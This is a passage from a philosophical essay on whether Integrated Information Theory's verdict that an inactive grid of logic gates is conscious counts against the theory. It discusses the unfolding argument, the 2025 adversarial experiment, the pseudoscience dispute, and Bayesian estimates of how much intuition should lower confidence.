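4. A judgement that people would make either way is no evidence, unless they have a separate reason to think that things without these signs lack experience.
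5. Nobody has such a reason for things as unlike animals as the grid.
6. So people's judgement about the grid is no evidence that it has no experience.

The experiments give step 1 reasonable support, although none of them tested it on a grid. Step 5 is more doubtful. Someone might argue that brain research shows experience requires information to be broadcast widely, which doesn't happen in the grid. If the research is good, it provides the separate reason that step 4 requires. But then the research counts against a conscious grid, and the intuition adds little.

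The argument might seem to prove too much, because it looks easy to adapt to other people. We judge that they are conscious because they talk, move and have expressive faces. A philosophical zombie would share all these features, so we would judge other people conscious even if they weren't. If this makes our judgement about the grid worthless, it might seem to make our judgement about other people worthless too.

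The two cases differ in whether we have a separate reason to trust the signs. Each of us knows one case in which talking, moving and having a human brain go together with experience. Other people have brains like ours, develop as we do and share our ancestry. If I were the only conscious person, there would have to be some unexplained difference between me and everyone else. One case is a small sample and won't convince a determined sceptic, but it gives us a reason to connect those signs with experience. We have nothing comparable for the grid, because none of us knows first-hand that an object without a brain lacks experience.

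The argument also undermines our intuitions about rocks, teaspoons and bags of crisps, which some people will take as a reason to reject it. But we can have other reasons to deny that teaspoons are conscious. For example, nothing about them is easier to explain if they have experiences, and no well-supported theory implies that they do. The grid is different only because IIT implies that it is conscious, so whether we can deny that it is conscious for the same reasons depends largely on how well supported IIT is.

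### Mistakes in both directions

People make mistakes both in attributing consciousness and in denying it, but for different reasons. They wrongly attribute it to things that imitate its signs, as the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film did. Finding out how the thing works can often correct this mistake. Someone who learns that a puppeteer is moving a crying puppet will stop worrying about its pain. Learning more about a dog instead strengthens the judgment that it can feel pain, because its nervous system is much like ours.

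People can wrongly deny that something has experiences when it can't show them. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. Researchers then found that newborns given stronger anaesthesia had much smaller hormonal responses to surgery and were less likely to have complications. Brain scans have also shown that some patients who seemed completely unaware could follow instructions to imagine playing tennis.

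People may also deny that something has experiences even when it has all the usual physical signs of them. In some of the research Reuter reviews, people don't attribute conscious states to a duplicated hamster. If the duplicate's brain is the same as the original's, most scientific theories imply that both have the same experiences.

So people's judgements that something is not conscious have been especially unreliable when the thing couldn't respond, and the grid can't respond either. But newborn babies and unresponsive patients have human brains, where researchers could look for other evidence of consciousness. Their cases show that a lack of behaviour is a poor reason to deny experience to something with a brain. Someone who denies that the grid is conscious because it never responds is reasoning much as those surgeons did. These cases don't count against denying it because the grid has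 no brain, though that reason needs support of its own.

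## What evidence besides intuition could decide

The best evidence about consciousness comes from people who can describe their experiences. Tononi thinks this evidence supports IIT, and that we can then use a well-supported theory to judge whether objects that can't describe anything are conscious. In the reply that Aaronson quoted, Tononi listed facts that any theory should explain: a person's consciousness depends on the cortex and not on the cerebellum, and it disappears in dreamless sleep and during some epileptic seizures.

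### The cerebellum, sleep and seizures

The cerebellum has far more neurons than the cortex, yet people remain conscious after losing it but not after losing the cortex, so consciousness can't depend simply on the number of neurons. Isolation from the cortex can't explain the difference either, because the cerebellum has many connections to it. Tononi attributes the difference to the cerebellum's lack of internal sideways connections, which under IIT means a low Φ.

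Someone who wakes from a dream can describe an experience, but the same person waking from dreamless sleep has nothing to describe, although their neurons are the same. During some seizures, people lose consciousness while their neurons fire intensely, so a high level of activity isn't enough for consciousness. IIT's proponents think that in both dreamless sleep and these seizures, neurons temporarily lose the ability to affect one another in many different ways.

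These findings count against crude theories, such as the idea that consciousness depends on how many neurons are firing. They give less reason to prefer IIT to its main rivals. Someone who thinks information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely can explain them by saying that the cerebellum takes no part in the broadcasting, and that broadcasting breaks down in dreamless sleep and seizures.

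### Whether the cerebellum and the grid deserve the same treatment

Aaronson accused Tononi of inconsistency for trusting common sense about the cerebellum but not about the grid. He made the same complaint about dreamless sleep, which might be full of experiences nobody remembers.

Virgil Griffith suggested that IIT's proponents could answer Aaronson's objection by appealing to the theory's axioms. Aaronson replied that this missed the point, because he was asking whether anyone may test the axioms by comparing their consequences with what people already believe. He said Tononi seemed willing to make that comparison only when it favoured IIT.

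A reader called Matt offered a better defence in a comment on Aaronson's second post. Tononi had claimed only that the cerebellum isn't involved in "our" consciousness, the kind that a person can report. IIT is supposed to identify the borders of a conscious system, so researchers can test whether it puts a speaker's cerebellum on the correct side. Matt thought only intuition or a theory could answer the different question of whether the cerebellum has a separate, trapped consciousness.

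Aaronson had noticed Tononi's careful wording but didn't think it helped. He replied that the cerebellum's low Φ can support IIT only if the fact that the cerebellum isn't the seat of our consciousness suggests that it isn't the seat of any consciousness. Anyone who accepts that inference should also accept that the grid's huge Φ is at least suggestive evidence against IIT.

Matt and Aaronson are each right about a different prediction. IIT implies that the cerebellum lies outside the system that supports a patient's reported experience, and doctors can test this by asking patients who have lost their cerebellum. IIT also implies that the cerebellum has little or no experience of its own, but these patients' reports can't test that. If the cerebellum had an enormous Φ but formed a separate system from the cortex, patients who lost it would still say that they felt much the same. So the evidence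 supports IIT's way of drawing borders around the consciousness of someone who can report it, but it doesn't show that a low Φ means no experience or that a high Φ means some. The verdict on the grid depends on the claim about high Φ, and the grid can't give reports that would let anyone check the borders of any consciousness it has.

### The same behaviour without the loops

Research on people might still indirectly support the claim that a grid is conscious, by showing that human experience depends on integration. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues argue in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that no experiment could show this.

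The argument relies on the difference between looped and one-way networks. Imagine a unit that switches on when a detector registers a flash, then stays on by feeding its output back into itself. An engineer could replace it with a row of units, one for each moment, in which each unit receives the detector's signal and passes its own state to the next. Until the row runs out, its output matches the loop's at every moment, but no unit ever affects an earlier one. Under IIT, a one-way network has no integrated information, so it can't be conscious.

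The same trick, called unfolding, works for much larger networks. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a network of n units that runs for T steps has a one-way equivalent with n(T + 1) units. Replacing a network of a million units that runs for a thousand steps would therefore take about a billion units. The one-way network ends in each possible state with the same probability as the original, but its integrated information is always zero.

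The paper also gives a small example with parity units, which resemble XOR gates. In a recurrent network of four units, each unit reads the other three and sometimes makes an error. After two steps, the first unit matches its own starting state about 58% of the time. In a one-way chain of four units, where each copies the one before it with occasional errors, the third unit matches the first unit's starting state exactly as often. Someone who saw only the starting state and the result two steps later couldn't tell which network produced it. They could tell after one step or three, because this short chain matches the recurrent network only at two steps. The larger construction works for any number of steps.

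Doerig and colleagues draw their conclusion from four premises:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements that researchers have tied to people's reports.
2. For every looped network there is a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it looks at their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

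If IIT's proponents admit that a copy of a human brain in which signals never loop back could be conscious, their theory is false. If they insist that the copy isn't conscious, even though it reports feelings exactly as a human does, no experiment can support them.

Proponents accept the mathematics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* grants that an unconscious one-way system could do anything a conscious looped system does, but holds that the two would still differ in what they are. Aaronson raised a similar worry in 2014, observing that a system of two weakly connected halves could simulate one with a high Φ. The two systems would behave identically, and only their Φ would distinguish the conscious one from the unconscious one.

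Doerig and colleagues also use Aaronson's examples to raise Φ without changing behaviour. They insert a device with a very high Φ into a one-way network, then add units that undo the device's effect on the signal. The network gives the same outputs as before, but now has the device's Φ. They list XOR grids among such devices, but they work from Aaronson's matrix, whose effect is known to be reversible. With this method, an engineer could build networks that behave identically but have a Φ of zero or an arbitrarily large Φ.

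The unfolded brain behaves just like a person but has no Φ, while the grid has a high Φ but no interesting behaviour. IIT's verdicts on both go against most people's intuitions, and nobody can test either verdict by asking for a report.

Doerig and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a surgeon replaces only the looped brain areas that process sound with a one-way implant that has the same inputs and outputs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still talks about enjoying the sound of rain. IIT implies that the patient's experience of sound has changed or disappeared. That contradicts an awake person's report of their own experience, which is much better evidence than anyone has about a grid. They admit that the hearing areas may not be separable enough for such an operation, but they think the argument would then apply to the whole brain.

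### What defenders of IIT reply

Some defenders reject the fourth premise. Researchers can't assume at the outset that a kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, but they can match activity with reports in many people and then rely on the activity when a report is missing or doubtful, as doctors already do with patients who can't respond. If researchers may look inside a system, they can easily tell an unfolded brain from an ordinary one. Defenders have also argued mathematically that accepting the fourth premise would make the argument rule out almost every theory of consciousness.

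Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who did his PhD with Tononi, makes a similar point in his 2023 defence of IIT, *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He and Johannes Kleiner developed a more general "substitution argument". Researchers infer what people experience from their behaviour, but a theory's predictions usually depend on something else, such as brain activity. If that can vary independently of behaviour, someone can always describe a system whose behaviour suggests one experience while the theory predicts another. Hoel says this problem affects every current theory he and Kleiner know of.

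Doerig and colleagues think theories based on function escape the unfolding argument. They describe a one-way network that copies information forward from layer to layer, where other processes can read it at any point. This network broadcasts information without loops, so a theory based on broadcasting can count it as conscious. This is a good reply, but the wider problem remains. An enormous table of stored answers could in principle produce the same behaviour without broadcasting anything, and a supporter of the broadcasting theory would have to deny that it was conscious despite its answers.

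Other defenders argue that IIT may not need reports to support it, because it starts from what each of us knows about our own consciousness. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that this makes matters worse. If experience can change while everything people say stays the same, they argue, then experience has no effect on what people say, and we have no reason to trust reports about experience, including those on which IIT bases its axioms.

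This reply seems too strong. People can be reliable when they say "I'm in the kitchen" even though a recording could play the same words in an empty kitchen. IIT's proponents identify a person's experience with a causal structure in the brain, and that structure could help produce what the person says. That a different mechanism could produce the same words doesn't show that the person's words are unrelated to the experience.

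Defenders of IIT can reasonably trust human reports and use them to find out what correlates with consciousness in human brains. Explaining why Φ correlates with it is harder. Doerig and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't equate integration with consciousness. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and looped networks usually need far fewer neurons than one-way networks that do the same work. Brains therefore integrate a lot of information when they are awake and busy, which is also when people are conscious. On this account, measures related to Φ could be useful for assessing patients even if IIT is false. But they would give us no reason to think the grid is conscious, because its integration doesn't accompany the kind of processing found in an awake brain.

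### What 256 people saw

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, a leading version of the broadcasting theory, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Proponents of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance what would count as a failure. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

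The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, such as one specific face. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls.

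| Question | IIT's prediction and the result | Workspace theory's prediction and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity carry information about the image? | Mainly at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. This held. | At the front as well. This held for the kind of image, but there was little or no sign of which way a face was turned. |
| How does the activity change over time? | The back stays active for as long as the image lasts. This held for the kind of image, but information about a face's orientation soon faded. | The front responds when the image appears and again when it disappears. The second response was missing. |
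| Which areas work in step? | Visual areas at the back stay synchronised while the image lasts. They synchronised only briefly. | The front briefly synchronises with areas that recognise faces and objects. The agreed measure didn't show this, though another measure did. |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, which holds that the connections within a network help to determine what someone experiences. They allow that the measurements may be to blame, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. Workspace theory predicted a frontal response when the images disappeared, and its absence is harder to blame on the measurements, because the same areas responded strongly when the images appeared and the researchers found responses to their disappearance elsewhere in the brain.

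None of the predictions were about grids. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested what each side says about the human brain. Every participant was awake and could see the images clearly. A proponent of IIT could respond to the failed prediction by changing the account of which brain areas matter or how they synchronise, and still hold that a grid of gates is conscious. Success wouldn't have added much support for that claim either, because someone who thinks experience requires living neurons at the back of the cortex could have made the same three predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 discussion of the results, concludes that the more important lesson is about what researchers can measure, because several theories share the predictions the study tested.

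Tononi and Koch make a prediction closer to the case of the grid. They expect that a person whose cortex was nearly silent could still be conscious, as long as the neurons were able to fire. If a drug or other intervention made the same neurons unable to fire, the experience should disappear, even though the recorded activity might look the same. If people later described a calm, empty experience from the first condition and nothing from the second, that would weaken one reason for thinking an inactive grid feels nothing, which is that nothing is happening in it. It wouldn't show that gates could replace the silent neurons and still produce the experience.

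*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for the next comparison of the two theories, in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from individual neurons in animals, which they couldn't do in the experiment on people. But animals can't describe an experience of empty space, so researchers will have to infer even more from behaviour.

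### How the grid became an example of pseudoscience

The researchers announced early results in June 2023. That September, an open letter called IIT pseudoscience and complained that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's central claims. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that 124 experts signed it. They included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland and the psychologist Bernard Baars, who first proposed the workspace theory.

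The letter's first example of what was wrong with IIT was that, according to the theory, an inactive grid of gates that does no useful computation could be conscious, "possibly even more so than humans". The signatories added that IIT could also count brain tissue grown in a dish, very early fetuses and perhaps plants as conscious. They thought the theory should be labelled "pseudoscience" until researchers could test it as a whole.

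Hoel published his reply the next day. He didn't find the idea of conscious brain tissue strange, and he thought many people could imagine an early fetus having some experience. He considered only the grid possibly "truly counterintuitive", and noted that IIT gives it just a bare awareness of space. He also argued that IIT attracts this kind of objection because it is precise enough to apply to any system. If someone defined a "workspace" equally precisely, critics could design an absurd machine that met the definition, such as a gigantic mechanical bulletin board, and the workspace theory would have to count it as extremely conscious.

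Hoel didn't claim that experiments had confirmed IIT. He conceded, as critics had complained, that other theories could have produced the predictions in the new study. But he thought this was true of the workspace theory too, and that no experiment had tested any theory of consciousness as a whole. Liad Mudrik, one of the study's leaders, said of IIT in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*: "Not only did we test it, we managed to falsify one of its predictions".

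The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Klincewicz and colleagues set out the critics' case at greater length, including their comparison between a conscious grid and a grid with a soul. Tononi and colleagues, now including Hoel, replied that the accusation showed a crisis in the dominant approach to consciousness, which treats it as a kind of computation. According to Zimmer, they also said the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In a third article, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge of pseudoscience and looked for lessons for the field.

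### Untestable or absurd

The critics complain that nobody can test whether the grid is conscious, and also that it obviously isn't. These two complaints need different evidence.

If nobody can test whether the grid is conscious, a workspace theory supporter's claim that it feels nothing can't be tested either. The lack of a test is therefore no reason to prefer one answer to the other. It may be a reason to give no answer, as researchers who study only human brains can do.

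Scientists also accept some claims they can't check directly. Nobody could send back a report from inside a black hole, but physicists take general relativity's implications about the interior seriously because the theory has passed demanding tests elsewhere. The critics' stronger objection is that IIT hasn't passed comparable tests. The experiments so far concern brain areas and patterns of activity, and their results would also fit theories on which integration isn't enough for consciousness. This objection would be just as serious if IIT had no strange implications.

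Critics who call a conscious grid absurd rely on the intuition that the grid feels nothing. Someone who trusts that intuition completely can't also use the grid to show that IIT is untestable, because they would be treating the intuition as a known fact that IIT has been tested against and failed to match. Aaronson is consistent, because he thinks IIT is wrong but precise enough to be shown wrong. A more cautious critic could also consistently hold that the grid is probably unconscious and that no experiment can confirm it, but this would make IIT a doubtful theory with some untestable implications rather than pseudoscience.

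### What simplicity and explanation can add

If experiments on people fit several theories equally well, a researcher might choose the simplest. IIT has an advantage because its central idea is that an experience is a causal structure, whether it occurs in neurons or in logic gates. A rival theory that limits consciousness to living tissue needs an extra condition and a reason for it. Schwitzgebel doubts that simplicity can settle such large questions, but scientists rely on it when they extend a law beyond the cases in which they found it.

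Scientists can usually discover when extending a theory to new cases has gone wrong. Newton's law of gravity worked well for the planets, so astronomers applied it to galaxies. When they measured how stars moved, they found that those far from the centres of galaxies move faster than the visible matter can explain. Most concluded that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen matter, while a few proposed changing the law. But if IIT's central idea holds for brains and fails for grids, no measurement of a grid will reveal the failure.

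It is also unclear how simple IIT is once someone writes down the formula for Φ. Sam Hopkins, one of Aaronson's readers, suggested checking whether different definitions converge on the same quantity. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computation in several different ways, including Alan Turing's imaginary machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a system of rules for rewriting symbols. The definitions turned out to cover the same set of problems, which suggested that the mathematicians had found something important. Aaronson agreed, and said he knew of no similar result that picked out Φ. He admitted that the same was true of measures of complexity, which he had worked on, so the lack of convergence may only mean that the subject is young. But it makes it harder to argue that Φ must be the right quantity because of its mathematical elegance.

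IIT's explanations are also weaker evidence when they concern facts researchers already knew. Doctors knew that people could live without a cerebellum long before Tononi proposed Φ, and a theorist can choose a measure that fits such facts. Correctly predicting something new would be stronger evidence, especially if rival theories predicted something else.

The theory Peli Grietzer imagined, which would let us work out from brain activity that someone was smelling roses, would do this many times over. In the 2025 study, a computer program could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a patient was looking at a face or an object, using electrodes at the back of the cortex. But the program was trained on recordings from the same patients. Nobody had used IIT to calculate beforehand what pattern of activity the experience of a face should have.

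## How much one strange verdict should lower confidence in a theory

No experiment can yet check whether the grid is conscious, so the objection to IIT depends heavily on how much weight to give people's judgement that it isn't. Probability theory can show what each side has to assume, but it can't settle the question. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

### From a judgement to a number

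Suppose someone gives a theory a 30% chance of being true before considering what it implies about the grid. The theory implies that the grid is conscious, and its rivals, which share the other 70%, all imply that it isn't. The evidence is that people judge the grid to be unconscious. How much this matters depends on the Bayes factor, which is the probability that people would make this judgement if the grid were unconscious, divided by the probability that they would make it if the grid were conscious.

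If people call an unconscious grid unconscious 98% of the time, and would call a conscious grid unconscious 20% of the time, the Bayes factor is 98 divided by 20, or 4.9. To see how this affects a theory we are 30% confident in, imagine 1,000 such theories, each implying that a different device is conscious. About 300 of the theories are true, and people wrongly call 60 of those 300 conscious devices unconscious. The other 700 devices are unconscious, and people call about 686 of them unconscious. People therefore call 746 devices unconscious, and only 60 of these, or about 8%, belong to true theories. So confidence in the theory should fall from 30% to 8%.

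| Chance that people would call a conscious grid unconscious | Bayes factor | Confidence in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 28% |
| 20% | 4.9 | 8% |
| 1% | 98 | 0.4% |

Tononi's view is close to the 90% row, because he thinks people judge unfamiliar things by how much they resemble us and so would probably call the grid unconscious whether or not it was. Aaronson's view is close to the 1% row, because he regards the judgement that the grid is unconscious as one of the clearest we have. His strongest statements imply a chance of zero, but his concession about Grietzer's theory and the potato chips fits a very small chance better. The 20% row suits someone who counts the intuition as evidence but thinks a good theory could outweigh it, as Block did with his intuition about the nation of China.

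### Starting from the fact instead of the judgement

Aaronson could object that this calculation uses the wrong evidence. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, defends people who cite the existence of tables as a reason to reject a philosophical theory that denies it. He argues that whatever a person knows is part of their evidence, and that it is irrational to ignore relevant evidence. If Aaronson knows that the grid is unconscious, he can start from that fact instead of from people's opinions about it. IIT contradicts that fact, so its probability would be zero.

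Kelly's examples include the existence of wooden tables and the fact that people slaughter cows for food. He admits that a prejudice can feel just like knowledge to the person who holds it, and that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it. We can see and touch tables, but someone who claims to know that the grid feels nothing has to explain how they know. Both sides can agree that people judge that the grid feels nothing, so the calculation starts from that fact.

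A very low probability needn't be permanent. Kelly explains that science overturns common sense mainly through surprising predictions that turn out to be right. Someone can give a theory almost no chance and still accept that a certain observation would make it probable, because they don't expect anyone to make that observation. Suppose some experimental result had a 90% chance of occurring if IIT were true and a 5% chance if any of its rivals were. If researchers found it, IIT would become 18 times more probable relative to its rivals. Confidence in IIT would rise from 8% to about 61%. Someone who had started at 0.4% would only reach about 7%, but a second, independent success of the same kind would take them to 59%.

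Kelly thinks purely philosophical theories can't make up for a strange verdict with successful predictions. No observation could confirm that chairs don't exist, for example. IIT falls between empirical and purely philosophical theories, because researchers can test its predictions about human brains, but its verdict on an isolated grid makes no difference to anything they can observe.

### How often people would miss a conscious grid

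Philosophers call a belief sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. If I'm standing outside, my belief that it isn't raining is sensitive, because I would feel the rain. The belief that the grid feels nothing seems insensitive, since nobody would notice if the grid had an experience of empty space. The Bayes factor turns this yes-or-no test into a matter of degree.

When applying the test, it is better to ask how good people are at recognising consciousness in general, and whether this ability is likely to work on grids, than to ask only what causes their verdicts. What people say depends on what happens in their brains, and brains would work in the same way whether or not IIT was true. This suggests that people would call the grid unconscious just as often either way, which would make the Bayes factor exactly 1. But the same reasoning would make our judgement that other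 people are conscious worthless too.

Robert Cummins complained that nobody can calibrate intuitions. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins thought the only independent check on an intuition was a complete theory of the subject, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the intuition. Irikefe answers that eyesight would also fail this standard, because a specialist who tests a patient's eyes has to rely on their own eyes, which another specialist can test only by looking.

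Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a more realistic standard, which they call extrapolative calibration. It requires some cases in which we already know that an instrument works, and an account of how it works that gives us reason to trust it in other cases. Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophers could currently meet this standard. Irikefe thinks they can if they stick to "mundane" cases, meaning ones that could easily happen in the world as it is, such as someone reading the time from a stopped clock. By contrast, people shouldn't put much trust in their intuitions about Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Climenhaga, in *When are intuitions a good guide to reality*, similarly holds that there are legitimate ways to sort reliable intuitions from unreliable ones, in reply to Edouard Machery, who had argued that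 intuitions vary between cultures and with how a case is worded.

The grid doesn't fit neatly into Irikefe's scheme. It is much more mundane than Swampman, since an engineer could build a small one from ordinary parts. But Irikefe trusts people's verdicts on mundane cases because their everyday skills are still working under normal conditions. He compares them to ordinary chess players, who can understand an unfamiliar move because the board and pieces haven't changed. The surveys suggest that people recognise feelings by signs that a grid would lack even if it were conscious. That is a reason to distrust their verdict on the grid, and it favours a figure closer to Tononi's 90% than to Aaronson's 1%.

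Someone could defend a lower figure by citing evidence that experience requires something the grid lacks. But that evidence would already count against IIT directly, so using it to lower this figure too would count it twice.

### A thousand people who agree

The calculation treats "people judge the grid unconscious" as a single piece of evidence, however many people agree. Asking more people who can't detect experience in a grid adds little evidence about the grid. Treating their judgements as independent would therefore make the combined Bayes factor far too large. If each judgement had a factor of 4.9, ten people would give a combined factor of about eight million. Even on Tononi's figure of 90%, a thousand people would give a factor of about 10³⁷.

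Multiplying Bayes factors in this way works only if people's mistakes are independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example from Wittgenstein. A man who doubts a story in his newspaper buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper would be a better check, but not much better if both papers had relied on the same news agency.

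Kelly (2011) argues in *Consensus Gentium* that agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. If ten people separately work through a hard sum and all get 138, the answer is probably 138. But if nine copied from the tenth, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's answer. People haven't copied their opinions about the grid from one another, but a shared tendency could have much the same effect. Kelly imagines one world in which everyone is born believing in God and another in which everyone comes to believe through experience. He thinks the agreement would usually be better evidence in the second, because in the first people might have evolved the belief because it was useful, whether or not it was true.

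Suppose that if the grid is conscious, there is a 20% chance that a shared tendency makes everyone call it unconscious. Then even if a million people agree that it is unconscious, the Bayes factor can't exceed 5, because there was a 20% chance that they would all say so even if the grid is conscious. Confidence in the theory therefore can't fall below about 8%. If the chance of a shared mistake is 90%, the factor can't exceed about 1.1, and confidence can't fall below about 28%.

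The first few people to agree add some evidence by showing that the judgement isn't just a quirk of Aaronson's. Kelly points out that agreement can also reassure someone that they haven't made a mistake in assessing shared evidence. After that, it would be more useful to ask people who are unlikely to share the same tendency. For instance, if experienced IIT researchers still felt that the grid was unconscious, that would be more informative than another thousand replies from the public.

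### When every theory has strange verdicts

So far only one theory has had a strange verdict. If Schwitzgebel is right that every well-developed theory is bizarre somewhere, all of them should lose some credibility. We can represent this by multiplying each theory's probability by a penalty and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. A penalty of 1/4 means that people's contrary judgement is a quarter as probable as it would be if the theory had no strange verdict.

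| Theory | Starting confidence | Every penalty is 1/4 | Penalties of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10 | Penalties of 1/10, 1/2 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 72% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 22% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 6% | 20% |

The size of the drop in confidence depends on how bizarre each theory is compared with the others, because equal penalties cancel out when we rescale. In the last column, theory A starts as the most probable theory but ends well behind B, because A's verdicts are much stranger.

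If B is the theory that counts the grid as conscious, a critic who applied a penalty factor of 1/4 to B alone would lower its probability from 30% to about 10%. That would be fair only if A and C had no strange verdicts of their own. But a defender of B has to argue that A and C are at least as bizarre as B, not just that all theories are bizarre.

We should also avoid counting the same conflict against a theory several times. IIT's verdicts on Aaronson's error-correcting circuits, expanders and square grids all conflict with one belief, that a circuit which does nothing intelligent has no experience. If that belief is wrong, all three objections probably fail, so the second and third should lower confidence in IIT only a little further. The verdict that voters lose consciousness in an election conflicts with a separate and better-supported belief, so it should lower confidence separately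 and by more.

### A model that combines thirteen theories

Researchers have started to build numerical models that combine several theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model as the first systematic model of its kind for AI systems. The model's 13 "stances" include scientific theories, such as IIT and global workspace theory, and informal views, such as the view that something is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

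Shiller and colleagues start by giving every system a one-in-six chance of being conscious. They then use 206 indicators, such as whether the system is made of carbon compounds or represents itself differently from other things, as evidence about broader features, such as attention and intelligence. How strongly those features count for or against consciousness depends on the stance one takes on consciousness. The researchers average the results across stances, giving more weight to those that a group of 13 experts found more plausible.

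| System | Final probability of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Humans | 85% |
| Chickens | 49% |
| Language models from 2024 | 8% |
| ELIZA | 0.6% |

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, picked out keywords and replied using fixed scripts. Its estimated chance of being conscious was no more than 3% under any stance.

Shiller and colleagues warn against taking these percentages literally, because they depend heavily on the starting figure of one in six. If the probability for humans started at 50%, it would end at 95%. The researchers put more trust in the ranking of the systems and in whether the evidence raised or lowered each system's probability.

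They can't compare the results with the truth, so they partly check the model by asking whether it gives plausible answers about familiar systems. This is close to Aaronson's test. They also say that a stance may be doubtful if it gives humans a low probability of being conscious. They count the very low result for ELIZA as a sign that the model works, so we can't also use that result as independent evidence that simple devices are unconscious.

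The model also doesn't show how much a strange verdict should count against a theory. Its weights come from the experts' ratings and don't fall automatically when a stance gives an odd result. Suppose someone used the same kind of average for the grid, with the probability that it is conscious set at 100% under IIT and 0% under the other twelve stances. With equal weights, the average would be 1 in 13, or about 8%, however strong anyone's intuition was. To account for the intuition, they would have to adjust the weights first, as in the calculations above.

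### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Supporters can change parts of a theory, so a verdict may count against one version and not another. Suppose the original 30% is split equally between full IIT and the weaker version, on which a high Φ is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and that the weaker version implies the grid is unconscious. If people would judge a conscious grid to be unconscious 20% of the time, full IIT falls from 15% to about 3%, while the weaker version rises from 15% to 17%. IIT as a family falls from 30% to about 20%, most of which now belongs to the weaker version.

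This also limits how much successful experiments could support the theory's verdict about the grid. If both versions predict the same result in human brains, that result raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the weaker version remains about five times as probable as the full one. But a version that merely adds "except for grids" should start with a very low probability.

The true theory may also be missing from the list. Suppose we reserve 20% for theories nobody has thought of, and guess that the grid has an even chance of being conscious if one of them is true. If full IIT again starts at 30%, that leaves 50% for the known rivals. With the same 20% chance of missing a conscious grid, full IIT now ends at 9% instead of 8%. But the probability that the grid is conscious is 12%, because one of the unknown theories might also imply it. So evidence against IIT isn't equally strong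 evidence against a conscious grid. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an unknown theory to their model but decided against it because they didn't know how probable to make it or what it would predict.

The calculation also goes wrong if the intuition has already influenced the starting figures. If a theorist makes intelligence a requirement for consciousness specifically to exclude simple circuits, the theory's agreement with people about the grid should not further raise confidence in it.

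The same can happen to someone assessing IIT. A reader who first heard of the theory through Aaronson's posts may have settled on 30% confidence with the grid already in mind. Lowering that figure again would count the objection twice. To avoid this, they would have to estimate how plausible they would have found IIT knowing only its axioms and its account of the brain, which is hard because the theory is so closely associated with the grid.
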